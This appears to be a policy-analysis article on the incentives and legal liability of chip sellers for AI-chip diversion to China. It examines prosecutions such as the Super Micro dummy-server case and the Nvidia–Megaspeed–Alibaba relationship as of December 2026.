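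Shavell also found that such firms respond better to a negligence rule, under which taking proper care removes liability. Suppose a check costs the reseller $300,000 and lowers its chance of losing its $5 million from 10% to 6%. Under strict liability, the check saves the reseller $200,000 on average, which is less than it costs. Under negligence, it saves $500,000 on average, because a reseller that has made the check cannot be liable. Shavell's model concerns accidents, which bring the injurer no profit, so it probably overstates how careful chip resellers would be. The knowledge standard also removes part of negligence's advantage, since a reseller that skips the check may escape liability too.

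Shavell (2005) later considered requiring firms to have a minimum amount of assets to take part in a risky activity. This keeps out some firms that would take excessive risks, but also some small firms whose business would do more good than harm. Prison is another way to deter people without money. Arlen and Kraakman consider it expensive and only a partial solution, and American prosecutors can use it only against people they can arrest.

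There is also a case for making a richer party liable. Arlen and Kraakman justify corporate liability partly by arguing that guilty employees often cannot pay a fine large enough to deter them. The same reasoning applies when a wealthy firm supplies a poor reseller. But an employer can give its staff orders and dismiss them, while a designer or server maker has only its contract with the reseller and the threat of ending supply.

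### When chips are scarce

We have assumed so far that the seller has no other buyer. A seller with a queue of honest customers who would pay the same price loses almost nothing by refusing a doubtful order, because it can sell the servers to the next customer. In the original example, the seller refuses once it can recover more than 97% of its margin by selling to someone else.

Scarcity also makes checking worthwhile, and at a lower threshold. A seller with a perfect free check refuses only the bad orders, so it gains from the check if it can recover more than 90% of the margin. The check is most valuable when *a* is 0.97, where it is worth about $1.3 million on the $100 million order, enough to pay for many site visits. Above that, its value falls because the seller can refuse every doubtful customer at little loss, without finding out which are honest. Such refusals would hurt legitimate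 customers that look doubtful, such as a new data-centre company in Malaysia with a poor website.

Some evidence suggests that *a* has been high for Nvidia. In the quarter to October 2026, the company reported revenue 103% higher than a year before and a gross margin of about 75%. These figures are consistent with a queue of buyers, but they don't show how quickly Nvidia could have resold any particular order.

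The scarcity argument therefore seems to merit some weight, but it holds only if the honest buyer pays about as much as the diverter. If the diverter offers 10% more, a seller that refuses the $100 million order gives up $10 million in profit that no honest buyer will replace, while the expected penalty for accepting is only $6 million even if diversion is certain. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, describes China as willing to pay a lot to catch up in AI. Most of any premium probably goes to the reseller closest to the smuggler, and that reseller is also the seller best placed to detect the scheme. Nvidia would receive little of the premium because it would be selling to a server maker at its usual price.

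Scarcity may also end. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October, according to secwatch.observer. If demand weakened, the company would have to pay for that supply without enough buyers for it. Refusing an order would then lose it the margin and leave it with the cost of the unsold goods, a cost it also bore with the H20 in 2025. Sellers would have the strongest reason to accept doubtful orders in a slump, when honest customers were cutting back.

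### Nvidia's argument that diversion does not pay

In March 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson called diversion "a losing proposition across the board", saying that Nvidia gives no service or support to diverted systems and that enforcement is "rigorous and effective" (Gizmodo, *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling $2.5 Billion of AI Tech*).

A large AI cluster needs frequent repairs and software updates, so a buyer who cannot call the manufacturer will get less out of it. The seller, however, has already been paid, and if anything saves the expense of maintaining the machines. The lack of support may lower *s* by deterring some diverters, but it does not increase what the seller loses by shipping to the rest.

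Buyers have also found substitutes for Nvidia's support. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware-review outlet, documents independent repair shops in China that salvage components from banned Nvidia processors and modify them by hand, as well as middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers. This shows that buyers can keep individual processors running without Nvidia. It is weaker evidence that they can do the same for clusters of thousands, where the network and software matter as much as the chips.

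People keep buying smuggled Nvidia chips. Some buyers may regret it, but presumably not all of them are mistaken. In July 2026, *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating Supermicro smuggling scandal* (Martindale, 2026) described Nvidia's hardware as still worth smuggling despite China's efforts to develop its own chips. Nvidia had earlier dismissed reports of chip smuggling as "tall tales" and said there was no evidence of any diversion, according to FDD, but on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

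The remaining claim, about enforcement, amounts to saying that *p* and *q* are high. If they were, the third row of the table would apply and a seller would need no other reason to refuse. The record of detection and penalties is the place to check whether they are.

### The firm and its sales staff

Employees decide on a company's orders, and their interests can differ from the company's. A salesperson paid by volume may gain from accepting a doubtful order even when the company would be better off refusing it.

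Suppose that chips are so scarce that the company can resell the whole $100 million order at once. Refusing the order then costs the company nothing, but the salesperson loses a commission of, say, $200,000 if the next customer in the queue belongs to a colleague. If the penalty for diversion, in prison time and a lost career, is equivalent to $10 million for the salesperson, and the probabilities are the same as in the original example, the expected cost of pushing the order through is $60,000. That is less than the commission, so the salesperson gains by vouching for the customer. Scarcity therefore protects the company only if someone who earns no commission decides whether to accept the order.

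Arlen and Kraakman note that basing pay and promotion on short-run profits encourages profitable misconduct, especially when the individual is less likely than the firm to be punished. They cite studies that found more of certain corporate crimes in firms that did this. Basing pay on long-run profits would help, since those profits are net of any later fines. A chip seller could, for example, hold back part of the commission until someone confirmed that the servers were still in place a year later. This works less well where staff change jobs often. High wages can also deter misconduct, because employees have more to lose if they are fired, but they do little to deter someone who expects to lose the job anyway, such as a salesperson about to miss a target.

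Companies usually give a separate compliance team the power to stop a sale. Arlen and Kraakman call such a control an internal gate, which a wrongdoer can get past only with effort and skill. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor at the server maker Super Micro with a scheme that allegedly used dummy servers to mislead the firm's compliance team. The company is not a defendant. FDD calls the case a clear failure of industry self-policing, but if the charges are true, insiders deceived a compliance team that was checking, which is a different failure from a company preferring not to look.

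The company may still have to answer for such insiders. Under the general American rule that Arlen and Kraakman describe, a firm is criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, even if they break its express instructions. A board that wants to avoid this liability has to worry about its top salespeople as well as unusual customers. In the Super Micro case, the compliance team would have had to stop a co-founder who ran business development and sat on the board.

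## How servers were diverted, according to US prosecutors

Since August 2025, US prosecutors have described several alleged diversion schemes in detail, often quoting the defendants' messages. Two men have pleaded guilty, one in New York and one in Texas. Most of the other allegations remain unproven, and the law presumes the other defendants innocent.

### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker also known as Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment charges all three with conspiring to violate export law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United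 States. The export charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

The declared buyer was a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors identify only as Company-1. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China and directed Company-1's executives to place the orders. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. False documents listed Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro would generally not have needed a licence to supply a genuine end user in a country such as Malaysia.

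Company-1's server purchases in 2024 and 2025 totaled about $2.5 billion, which news reports often wrongly give as the amount smuggled. The only specific amount prosecutors say went to China is at least $510 million worth of servers, between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that "massive quantities" went there over the whole scheme, so the true figure could be much higher.

The $510 million of servers left at about the time new export restrictions were due to start, on 13 May 2025 (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*). The restrictions, evidently the AI Diffusion Rule, had been announced that January. That month, Liaw allegedly texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" and a few days later offered to ship the company's 512 B200s, a Blackwell chip, by February. These messages prove little on their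 own, since a seller with an honest customer in Southeast Asia would also have hurried to ship before a new licence requirement began.

Liaw's alleged reactions to news of arrests look worse. In March 2025 the executive sent him an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. That August, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests. He replied with a row of sobbing emojis and, according to the indictment, continued working with Chang and Sun. It is harder to see why an honest customer would have needed reassurance than why an honest supplier might find such news upsetting.

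### How the alleged scheme got past the compliance team

Company-1 was already Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 fiscal year, with $99.7 million in purchases, and its orders then grew much larger. Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly also helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

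Prosecutors allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff to handle an audit in late 2024. Super Micro planned a stricter audit for August 2025, and Chang and Sun allegedly prepared for it by filling Company-1's warehouses with dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. Sun expected this to take about 100 people. During the audit, the Super Micro employee responsible for it was allegedly elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense. Sun provided photos and videos of the dummy servers instead, according to the news station KION. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and allegedly placed new orders within days.

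Even a diligent auditor might have accepted the replicas if the only task was to count boxes. But servers still in boxes should have looked suspicious, because a company that buys AI servers for its own use normally wants them running. At 10 kilowatts each, 2,107 servers would draw about 21 megawatts. Super Micro could have asked to see the servers working or to see the electricity bills, and dummy servers would have failed both tests. A genuine buyer may have to store some servers while it waits for a building, but it would then need a good reason to keep ordering more.

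In December 2025, BIS sent an officer for an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter says they are. Sun allegedly used the dummies again, introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions. Surveillance cameras had recorded him and a broker preparing the dummies. It is unclear whether the officer believed him. The Justice Department says the staging was an attempt to pass the inspection. Prosecutors charged the three men about three months after the check.

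### Super Micro's reply and the state of the case

Super Micro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant. Liaw resigned from the board the next day, and the company dismissed Sun. Charles Liang, the chief executive and another co-founder, wrote to investors that Super Micro was a victim.

The alleged staging of thousands of dummy servers for Super Micro's auditors suggests that someone at the company still needed to be deceived. But the "friendly" auditor and the employee who missed the audit both worked for Super Micro, so the compliance team may not have been entirely reliable.

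The board's independent directors investigated, and in August 2026 the company announced that they had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme or that the company had sold controlled products to banned parties. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) notes that the company gave few details. The company did say that it had disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules, and had dismissed some of them. Those employees may not have known about any diversion, but the disciplinary action suggests that the problems went beyond three people.

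An earlier internal review makes the findings less reassuring. In 2024, after Super Micro's auditor resigned, a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone knew of diversion or tried to evade the export rules. If the indictment is right, the scheme was already under way by then. A sample of 11 can easily miss one dishonest customer, especially when a senior executive vouches for them.

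Super Micro has a conviction for an older scheme that used a similar route. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003. It paid a $150,000 criminal fine. BIS alleged that a senior sales director knew, or had reason to know, of the embargo, and the government charged none of the founders. Super Micro set up an internal export-control programme before the government brought charges. The sentencing memorandum described the fines as "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes".

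Sun and Liaw both pleaded not guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw pleads not guilty to Nvidia smuggling charges*. On 8 October 2026 Sun changed his plea and admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His guilty plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

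Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew. Liaw denies the charges. His trial was due to start in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a federal grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro for documents. Sun's sentencing is set for six months after the new trial date, so he would have time to testify if his plea deal requires it. Chang has not appeared in court. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has also demanded documents about customers, including Company-1, and Taiwanese authorities are investigating separately.

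### Hao Global, a buyer inside the United States

The Texas case began with a domestic sale. Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but it did no business until October 2024, when he began buying AI chips. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that he ran the company from a vacant office suite with a fake address.

Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, and prosecutors made the case public that December. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas said in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips over about seven months. More than $50 million of the funding came from China.

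The seller was Lenovo, according to The Wire China, a business news outlet. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from it for about $160 million, but he seems to have paid for only about a third of them. Covering Katy reports payments of $53 million. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS special agent's affidavit in a related case, describes a Houston company that made at least $60 million in purchases and whose goods and dates match Hao Global's. According to Fox, shipping records showed that the chips went on to China, some through Singapore and Malaysia.

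Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Because the sale took place inside the United States, Lenovo needed no licence, whoever owned the buyer. It still had to look into red flags, and Hao Global raised some. The company had no trading history, and anyone who visited its office would have found the suite empty. Lenovo did not say in its statement whether anyone had visited. BIS issued its detailed list of red flags for AI chips only in May 2025, as the purchases were ending, but its general guidance already applied.

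Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Prosecutors allege that the men's associates obtained Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for someone else. The purchasers allegedly claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, where exports needed no licence. Gong's workers then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand, and the export papers described the chips as ordinary computer parts.

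Fox writes that investigators learned in May 2025 of pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and that BIS detained them. The intended recipient thought an undercover agent had stolen the chips, and an associate offered $1 million for their release. Yuan allegedly helped arrange for inspectors to examine the chips before the payment. He and others also allegedly devised a false account of the customer, with a matching compliance history, to persuade BIS to release the chips. BIS could check that account against the relabelled chips it held, while a seller usually has only the customer's account.

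### The Thai orders that two companies stopped

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China through Thailand. The three men allegedly tried twice to obtain the chips but received none. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, supposedly for a Thai company, and 600 of them contained controlled chips. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

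The seller was a California hardware company that prosecutors did not name. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies it as probably Super Micro, based on a model number on a purchase order. Prosecutors have not accused the company of wrongdoing in this case.

Its staff became suspicious that January, when English asked them to copy Zheng and Kelly into emails about a compliance review. They replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. In February the chip designer, evidently Nvidia, could not verify the Thai end user. The server maker put the order on hold and refunded the money. In April English approached the same server maker again with an order for 500 servers, using a different Thai company and a new end-user certificate. That deal also failed, but the Justice Department does not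 say why.

An Nvidia spokesperson told CRN that the complaint "shows that our due diligence process works well", because the would-be smugglers failed Nvidia's screening and received no chips from the company. The facts in the complaint support this for the first order. They also show that Nvidia can check buyers it does not sell to directly, since English was buying from the server maker. That weakens Huang's argument that he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to, because Nvidia was already investigating those buyers in early 2024, at least for some large orders.

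But English and his partners were not hard to catch. They brought a man with a Chinese company into a conversation about export compliance, while the supposed Thai buyer took no part. A better-organised group would have had someone in Thailand to answer Nvidia's questions, as Company-1 allegedly had staff to answer Super Micro's. Losing the order would also have cost the suppliers little, because English himself wrote that the chips were "like gold", so they could probably have been sold to someone else.

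The men kept trying after the refusal. In March 2024, about a month after the first check failed, Kelly drafted a message looking for new partners, some of whom would act as a "pass through" for customers in China. Zheng told him to remove every mention of China. Unless someone reports them, refused buyers can take the same order to another seller.

In early 2024 someone reported English to BIS in an anonymous email with screenshots of the correspondence about the servers, according to CRN. The charges came two years later, after border officers detained Kelly's phone at Newark airport in February 2026 and investigators found the group's messages on it.

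### Earthmade and the first California case

Greg Lui owned Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested him on charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official who alleged that Lui had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government.

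Prosecutors allege that Lui and others bought restricted servers through Earthmade in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. According to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), false documents named end users and destinations that the rules allowed. In one deal, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them from Los Angeles to Malaysia's capital. One of his alleged partners afterwards told an official in Malaysia that a buyer in China had received them.

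According to the indictment, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024. A shipping company is an unlikely end user for AI servers, so these payments would have given an honest reseller good reason to ask who would use them. The manufacturer would not have seen the payments if it dealt only with Earthmade. Prosecutors have not said who made the servers or what Earthmade told the manufacturer about its customers.

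An earlier case from the same area allegedly used a similar route. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals, from Pasadena and El Monte, with illegally sending controlled Nvidia chips to China. The chips allegedly went through Malaysian and Singaporean freight forwarders between October 2022, when the controls began, and July 2025, according to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026). The paper points out that investigators in both California cases had to reconstruct the diversion from shipping and payment records, months or years later. This delay helps the paper's case for its own proposal, a way for chips to prove their location, but the dates support the claim.

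### Where the sellers' checks failed

The table compares the four cases in which the seller's part is clearest.

| Case | Declared end user | Value | Seller's part | Did a check stop the order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | A company in Southeast Asia | $2.5bn sold, at least $510m of it allegedly diverted | Insiders allegedly deceived the compliance team | No |
| Hao Global | A US customer | At least $160m exported or attempted | Lenovo says the buyer deceived it | No |
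| Thailand | Two Thai companies in turn | About $170m for the first order | Server maker and chip designer became suspicious | Yes, for the first order |
| Earthmade | Permitted users named in allegedly false papers | More than $300m | The reseller's owner allegedly took part | No |

Each of the three failures would need a different remedy. Lenovo might have stopped Hsu by checking its customer more carefully, perhaps just by sending someone to the office. Super Micro was already checking, but people who wanted the sale could allegedly influence who carried out the audit and what the auditor saw. An outside auditor reporting to the independent directors would have been harder to influence. If Earthmade's owner was part of the scheme, no questions Earthmade asked its customers would have helped. Only the firm supplying Earthmade could have refused the sale, and it would have had to ask about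 buyers it did not deal with.

False assurances about the buyer appear in all four cases. They are easy for a smuggler to produce, and in the Thailand case the signed certificate did not stop the order. The order failed because Nvidia looked for the end user and could not confirm that it was genuine. A certificate can still help the seller show that it did not know about a diversion. Lenovo's defence rests partly on the assurances that Hsu falsified.

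Prosecutors have not charged Lenovo or Super Micro themselves. The defendants are buyers, brokers, the owner of a reseller, and people from Super Micro. This is to be expected, because a criminal conviction requires proof of wilfulness and a large supplier can usually point to someone who lied to it. The grand jury's subpoena to Super Micro sought documents about Liaw and the others named in the indictment, so it does not show that the company is a target. If prosecutors did pursue Super Micro, they could try to attribute Liaw's alleged knowledge to the company. They could hardly make a similar argument against Lenovo, because Hsu lied to it.

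## Megaspeed and the checks Nvidia made

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys servers with Nvidia chips, installs them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out the computing time. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner in 2023, so it had a chance to examine the company directly, even though other firms supplied many of the servers. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. As of 5 December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against the company, its executives or Nvidia.

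People suspect Megaspeed of several things, which the law treats differently:

- Megaspeed may have had a hidden parent company in China. Sellers have needed a licence to ship AI chips to such a firm since November 2023.
- It may have sent chips on to China. That would be diversion, for which a seller is liable only if it went ahead with knowledge.
- It may have rented computing time to Chinese companies, which was generally legal until November 2026.

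A check can clear a customer of one of these and reveal nothing about the others.

### The certificate of November 2023

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It shared the 7Road name with a Chinese gaming and cloud firm. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* instead dates Megaspeed's start to 2023 and traces it to an offshore company that 7Road set up in Singapore with Chinese government money. It is unclear whether 7Road still had a stake by late 2023, but Megaspeed's old name alone gave a seller reason to ask about a connection.

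In November 2023 a holding company owned by Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's chief executive by 2025, transferred Megaspeed to a newly registered company in Singapore. Nvidia certified Megaspeed four days later, according to McGuire, who cites the *New York Times*. The transfer came three weeks after BIS extended its licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered firms everywhere. A company trying to avoid that requirement would have had reason to appear Singaporean.

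McGuire adds that Megaspeed had no customers and had never run a cloud or data-centre business. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. Nvidia could not have seen these year-end figures in November, but it could have asked for a bank statement and the name of the new holding company's owner.

A Chinese former name, an owner only days old and a reorganisation just after the new rule should together have been enough to start an inquiry. BIS published its list of red flags for AI chips only 18 months later, but its general guidance already applied. Still, each fact above has an innocent explanation. Companies often reorganise when the rules change, and a new AI cloud company may start with little more than a large customer's promise and borrow against it. McGuire says it remains an open question whether Nvidia ignored the warning signs.

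Nvidia may have certified Megaspeed because the reviewers accepted its registration in Singapore as sufficient, or because the people who wanted it as a customer had more say than the people checking it. These explanations seem more likely than fear of losing profit, since buyers were competing for Nvidia's chips at the time and Nvidia could probably have sold Megaspeed's share to somebody else.

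### Alibaba's money

Megaspeed's anchor customer, the large early client on which the rest of its business depended, was the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Nvidia may have known of the connection before anyone else. The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* cites three people who say Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Huang months before the October 2022 controls. An introduction then would have broken no export rule, but if the account is right, Nvidia had reason to see Huang as a route to Chinese demand when it reviewed Megaspeed, her company, the following year.

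The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that by June 2024 Megaspeed was about to buy $2 billion of Nvidia products, and that Alice Huang stood beside Jensen Huang at a gathering of major Asian customers in Taipei. The planned purchases were about 60 times the company's total assets six months earlier, so someone else was evidently going to pay for them.

Corporate records point to Alibaba. On 18 June 2024 Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged computer and network equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, report that Apex could claim the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations, and that the pledge was still active in November 2026. Apex's registered address is a building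 that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary lease. Journalists found this in company records, which a supplier's compliance staff could presumably have consulted too.

In May 2026, the US short-seller Culper Research alleged that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it stood to gain if investors believed the allegation.

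Better evidence came from Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025. Reuters reviewed them for an article AsiaOne published as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The contracts for export-controlled Nvidia hardware totalled US$13.3 billion. This total may differ from what Megaspeed spent on chips, because the records include customer deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as equipment orders, and some machines may be counted more than once.

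One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary, for 615 computing systems. Another is an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million a system, which suggests that each system is a whole rack of servers. If a system cost about that much, Apex's deposit covered the full price of the 615 systems in advance.

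A customer that pays for the machines, holds a claim on them as security and then uses them looks much like their owner. Apex could not have bought them directly without a licence, because its parent is in China. But both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power, and renting computing power abroad was legal. A customer paying a young company $2 billion in advance would also want security. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules, and the records contain no evidence of any hardware reaching China.

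Nvidia may never have seen the contracts, but it could have asked Megaspeed how a company with $33 million in assets would pay for $2 billion of equipment. An honest answer would have raised the possibility of a Chinese buyer.

### From the first inquiry to the "no sell" list

The US government noticed Megaspeed well before Nvidia stopped selling to it. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) gave this sequence:

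| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring turns up suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang |
| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in the criminal investigation |

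The two departments published this statement, which praised their own work, while they were under criticism for moving slowly. Even so, its dates are the best public record of who acted when.

Nvidia acted quickly, within weeks of the request for records, but the order of events suggests that the request, not Nvidia's own checks, prompted the decision. Nvidia may have had its own evidence by then, or it may have preferred not to sell to a company under investigation. Either way, 19 months had passed since Nvidia certified Megaspeed, and most of the warning signs from 2023 had been available throughout.

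That August, Nvidia's general counsel reportedly emailed the BIS investigators to say that a senior Commerce official had given permission to contact them about the case. The investigators declined to meet. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) attributes this account to an unnamed official quoted in the *New York Times*. A supplier that has handed over records may have good reasons to want to talk to investigators, so the email is weak evidence of how well Nvidia had checked its customer.

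Stanciuc reports that one of Nvidia's lawyers told a White House official that Alice Huang was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she claimed. But the government describes her as Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, and a holding company she owned had controlled Megaspeed until November 2023. If her title overstated her role, Nvidia needed to know who was in charge.

### What a site visit can show

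Nvidia says it visited Megaspeed's sites and found no diversion. This account deserves some weight, because an empty building would have been hard to miss and the visits went further than BIS's guidance generally requires.

How much weight the site visits deserve depends on what the visitors did. Walking through a data centre and seeing running servers shows that some of the chips are there. To learn whether any are missing, a visitor has to compare the serial numbers on site with those on every seller's invoices, and Nvidia did not issue all of the invoices. Even a full count shows only which chips were there that day. The Super Micro indictment describes dummy servers set out for visitors, although no one has alleged that Megaspeed did this.

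The New York Times reported that US workers found Megaspeed's orders of Nvidia products still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park, a data-centre site in Malaysia. The servers may have been left in boxes because that made them easier to ship onward, or because the site wasn't ready for them. Sedenak was still under construction when the newspaper photographed it. A later visit could have shown which explanation was right by checking whether the same machines were running.

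A site visit also cannot test two of the three suspicions, because a server in Malaysia looks the same whether its owner's parent company is in Singapore or Shanghai, and whether the person using it is in Bangkok or Beijing. In the Thai case of February 2024, Nvidia stopped an order because it could not confirm that the end user was genuine. Megaspeed would have passed that test easily, since it was a real company with real data centres. The doubt was about who owned and financed it, which has to be checked in ownership records and bank statements.

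In November 2026, Megaspeed said that it had cooperated with US inspections and had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors and independently verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A complete census would be good evidence about whether chips went to China, if the government could check it against the sellers' records. However, Megaspeed is paying for the census, and a count of processors will not show who owned the company.

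### Chips from other sellers

Megaspeed still obtained Nvidia chips while on Nvidia's list. It reportedly imported $787 million worth after the cut-off, and McGuire thinks some of these may have come from Aivres, Inspur's US affiliate. Some may also have been in servers that other firms had already bought when Nvidia made its decision, in which case Nvidia could not simply withhold them.

A "no sell" list binds only the company that keeps it. To cut a buyer off completely, Nvidia would have had to give the buyer's name to its server makers and distributors, and continue supplying them only if they also refused to sell to that buyer. It had the bargaining power to do this while chips were scarce, and after June 2025 it could hardly have claimed that it had no red flags about Megaspeed.

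Nvidia's treatment of Aivres suggests the company was slow to check resellers. AsiaOne reported on 1 December 2026 that, according to a spokesperson, Nvidia had no plans to supply Aivres and was still finishing its checks on the firm. The US government had put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023, and checking who owned Aivres should not have taken three years.

Until October 2025, the other sellers could have searched for Megaspeed and found nothing alarming, because Nvidia's list was internal and the government's inquiry was confidential. Then the *New York Times* published its investigation, and Senator Tom Cotton publicly asked Commerce to look into the company's "suspicious ownership, affiliations, or ties to U.S chip companies", as swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025) records. The sellers had less excuse after that, because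 a web search for the buyer's name would have turned up a red flag they needed to resolve.

### The listing of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the end-use check, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex, to the Entity List. BIS reviews applications for licences to supply them with a presumption of denial. The agency cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced computing goods. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. BIS can list a company on the basis of risk, without the proof of its actions that a conviction would require.

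Megaspeed has said that it did "lawful business" and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Singapore's investigation is still open.

The listing had effects that Nvidia's private decision did not. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne, a large data-centre operator, ended its dealings with Speedmatrix after BIS named it. Every seller and landlord can read the Entity List, and those covered by US export law have to obey it. If BIS had listed Megaspeed in the summer of 2025, most of the later imports would probably not have taken place. But an early listing might have led suspects to destroy evidence just as a criminal investigation was beginning.

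### What Huang told Congress

Jensen Huang gave evidence to House members behind closed doors on December 1, 2026, and to the Senate Banking Committee in public on December 3. In his written statement for the House, he wrote, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." In his written statement for the Senate, he wrote instead, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," and added that he had seen media reports of possible diversion and wanted to "get to the bottom of this".

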